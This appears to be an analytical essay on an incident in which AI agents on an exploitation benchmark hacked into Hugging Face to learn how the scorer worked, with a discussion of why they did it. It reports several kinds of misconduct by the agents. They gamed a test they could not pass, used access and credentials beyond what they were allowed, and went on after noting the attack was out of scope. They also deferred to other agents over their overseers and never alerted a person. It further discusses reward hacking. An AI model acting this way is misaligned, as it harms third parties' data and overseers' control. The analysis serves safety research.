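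In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

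ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to break into through the specified weakness. Many of the agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 per cent were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 per cent were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model classified the agents' motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check its classifications carefully.

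The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found many statements to this effect and no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its assignment. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined in. When the investigators searched all the transcripts, they found three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that tried.

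The transcripts behind this evidence were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model some of the attackers ran on, to read most of them. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so it may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. The investigators also couldn't question the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

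### What a better world model would have changed

The agents understood a lot about their surroundings. They learned how unfamiliar systems worked, predicted which actions would give them more access, and built on one another's discoveries. But after reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they mistakenly believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't included this check. Within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers, and they could have passed by submitting them.

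So a better world model might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because agents that knew how the scorer worked would have had little reason to look for clues there. It would not have prevented the cheating that led to the attack, because the agents had already been willing to find answers by a method that the instructions ruled out, and their main worry was that the scorer would detect this.

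The agents that said the attack was out of scope probably did not misread the goal either, since they stated the task's limits and then acted against them. Faulty priorities are the most likely cause. These agents seem to have given more weight to passing the test, or to helping the other agents, than to the limits in their instructions. Forgetting is unlikely, because in the transcripts the statement often came just before the agent continued. It would still be useful to know whether showing the agents their own statements again would have changed their choice.

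Some agents may also have had a faulty task model, because they treated the message board as an authority. One wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the board for permission first. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The first agent could recognize and respect a limit, but it had asked other agents for permission that only OpenAI could give. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had learned to collaborate in parts of their training, which may have encouraged them to treat the board this way.

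One of the investigators gives a personal view of the incident in a post on Planned Obsolescence, and a reader's comment there suggests a simpler explanation. The agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, and communicating or hiding information was useful for that. This fits the search for information about the scorer, but some agents risked their own tasks, or agreed to give them up, to gather information for others. Several had already decided that their own chances were close to zero because they thought the scorer would disqualify them for having seen an answer. They were probably wrong about that too, but an agent that cared only about its own task would have had no reason to help the others.

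### Is failing to foresee harm a world-model failure?

The agents' world models may deserve more of the blame than this. An attack on a company affects its employees and the people who trust it with their data. An agent that forecasts only what the attack will reveal about a scorer misses most of the result, and even if it understands its goal perfectly, it can't weigh a harm it didn't forecast. Most of the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote is about the scorer, the tasks and the other agents, and little of it is about what the attack would do to Hugging Face.

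An agent may also mistake a real system for part of a test. Suppose the storage account has a folder called "test-customers" that contains real people's records. An agent that deletes the folder because it thinks the records are invented is wrong about the state of the world, even if it understands the goal and wants to respect it. Agents that practise mostly in simulated companies could easily learn to make this mistake.

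*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a related failure. Its agents played text versions of simple grid games in which the visible reward leaves out something the designers care about. Training on the visible reward increased it, but didn't improve the agents' hidden safety scores and sometimes lowered them. According to the paper, the models were competent from the start, so they settled on a rewarding strategy before discovering the safe one. Like the agents in ARC-AGI-3 that committed early to a wrong rule, such an agent has learned too little about the alternatives, rather than weighing a harm and deciding to ignore it.

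This explanation fits only some of what happened at Hugging Face. One agent described what it had found as a real security breach. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risks, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. It must have had some idea of the harm it could do, because it avoided one kind. The agent that refused to take part probably ran on the same network as most of the others and had similar information, so a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain why it refused and they didn't.

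Blaming the world model for every harmful choice would also make that explanation impossible to test. A missing fact explains a choice only if the agent would choose differently once it knew that fact. Researchers could check this by giving agents an impossible task and a shortcut that runs through someone else's system. They could tell one group that the system is simulated, a second that it belongs to a real company, and a third both that it belongs to a real company and what damage the shortcut would do. If agents take the shortcut only when they think the system is simulated, or stop only when they learn about the damage, the missing fact was the problem. If all three groups take it, better knowledge of the world won't stop them.

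For safety, the researchers would have to simulate the system in all three groups, and some agents might guess this. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. An agent that doesn't believe the company is real has no new reason to stop, so the researchers would also have to check whether each agent believed what they told it.
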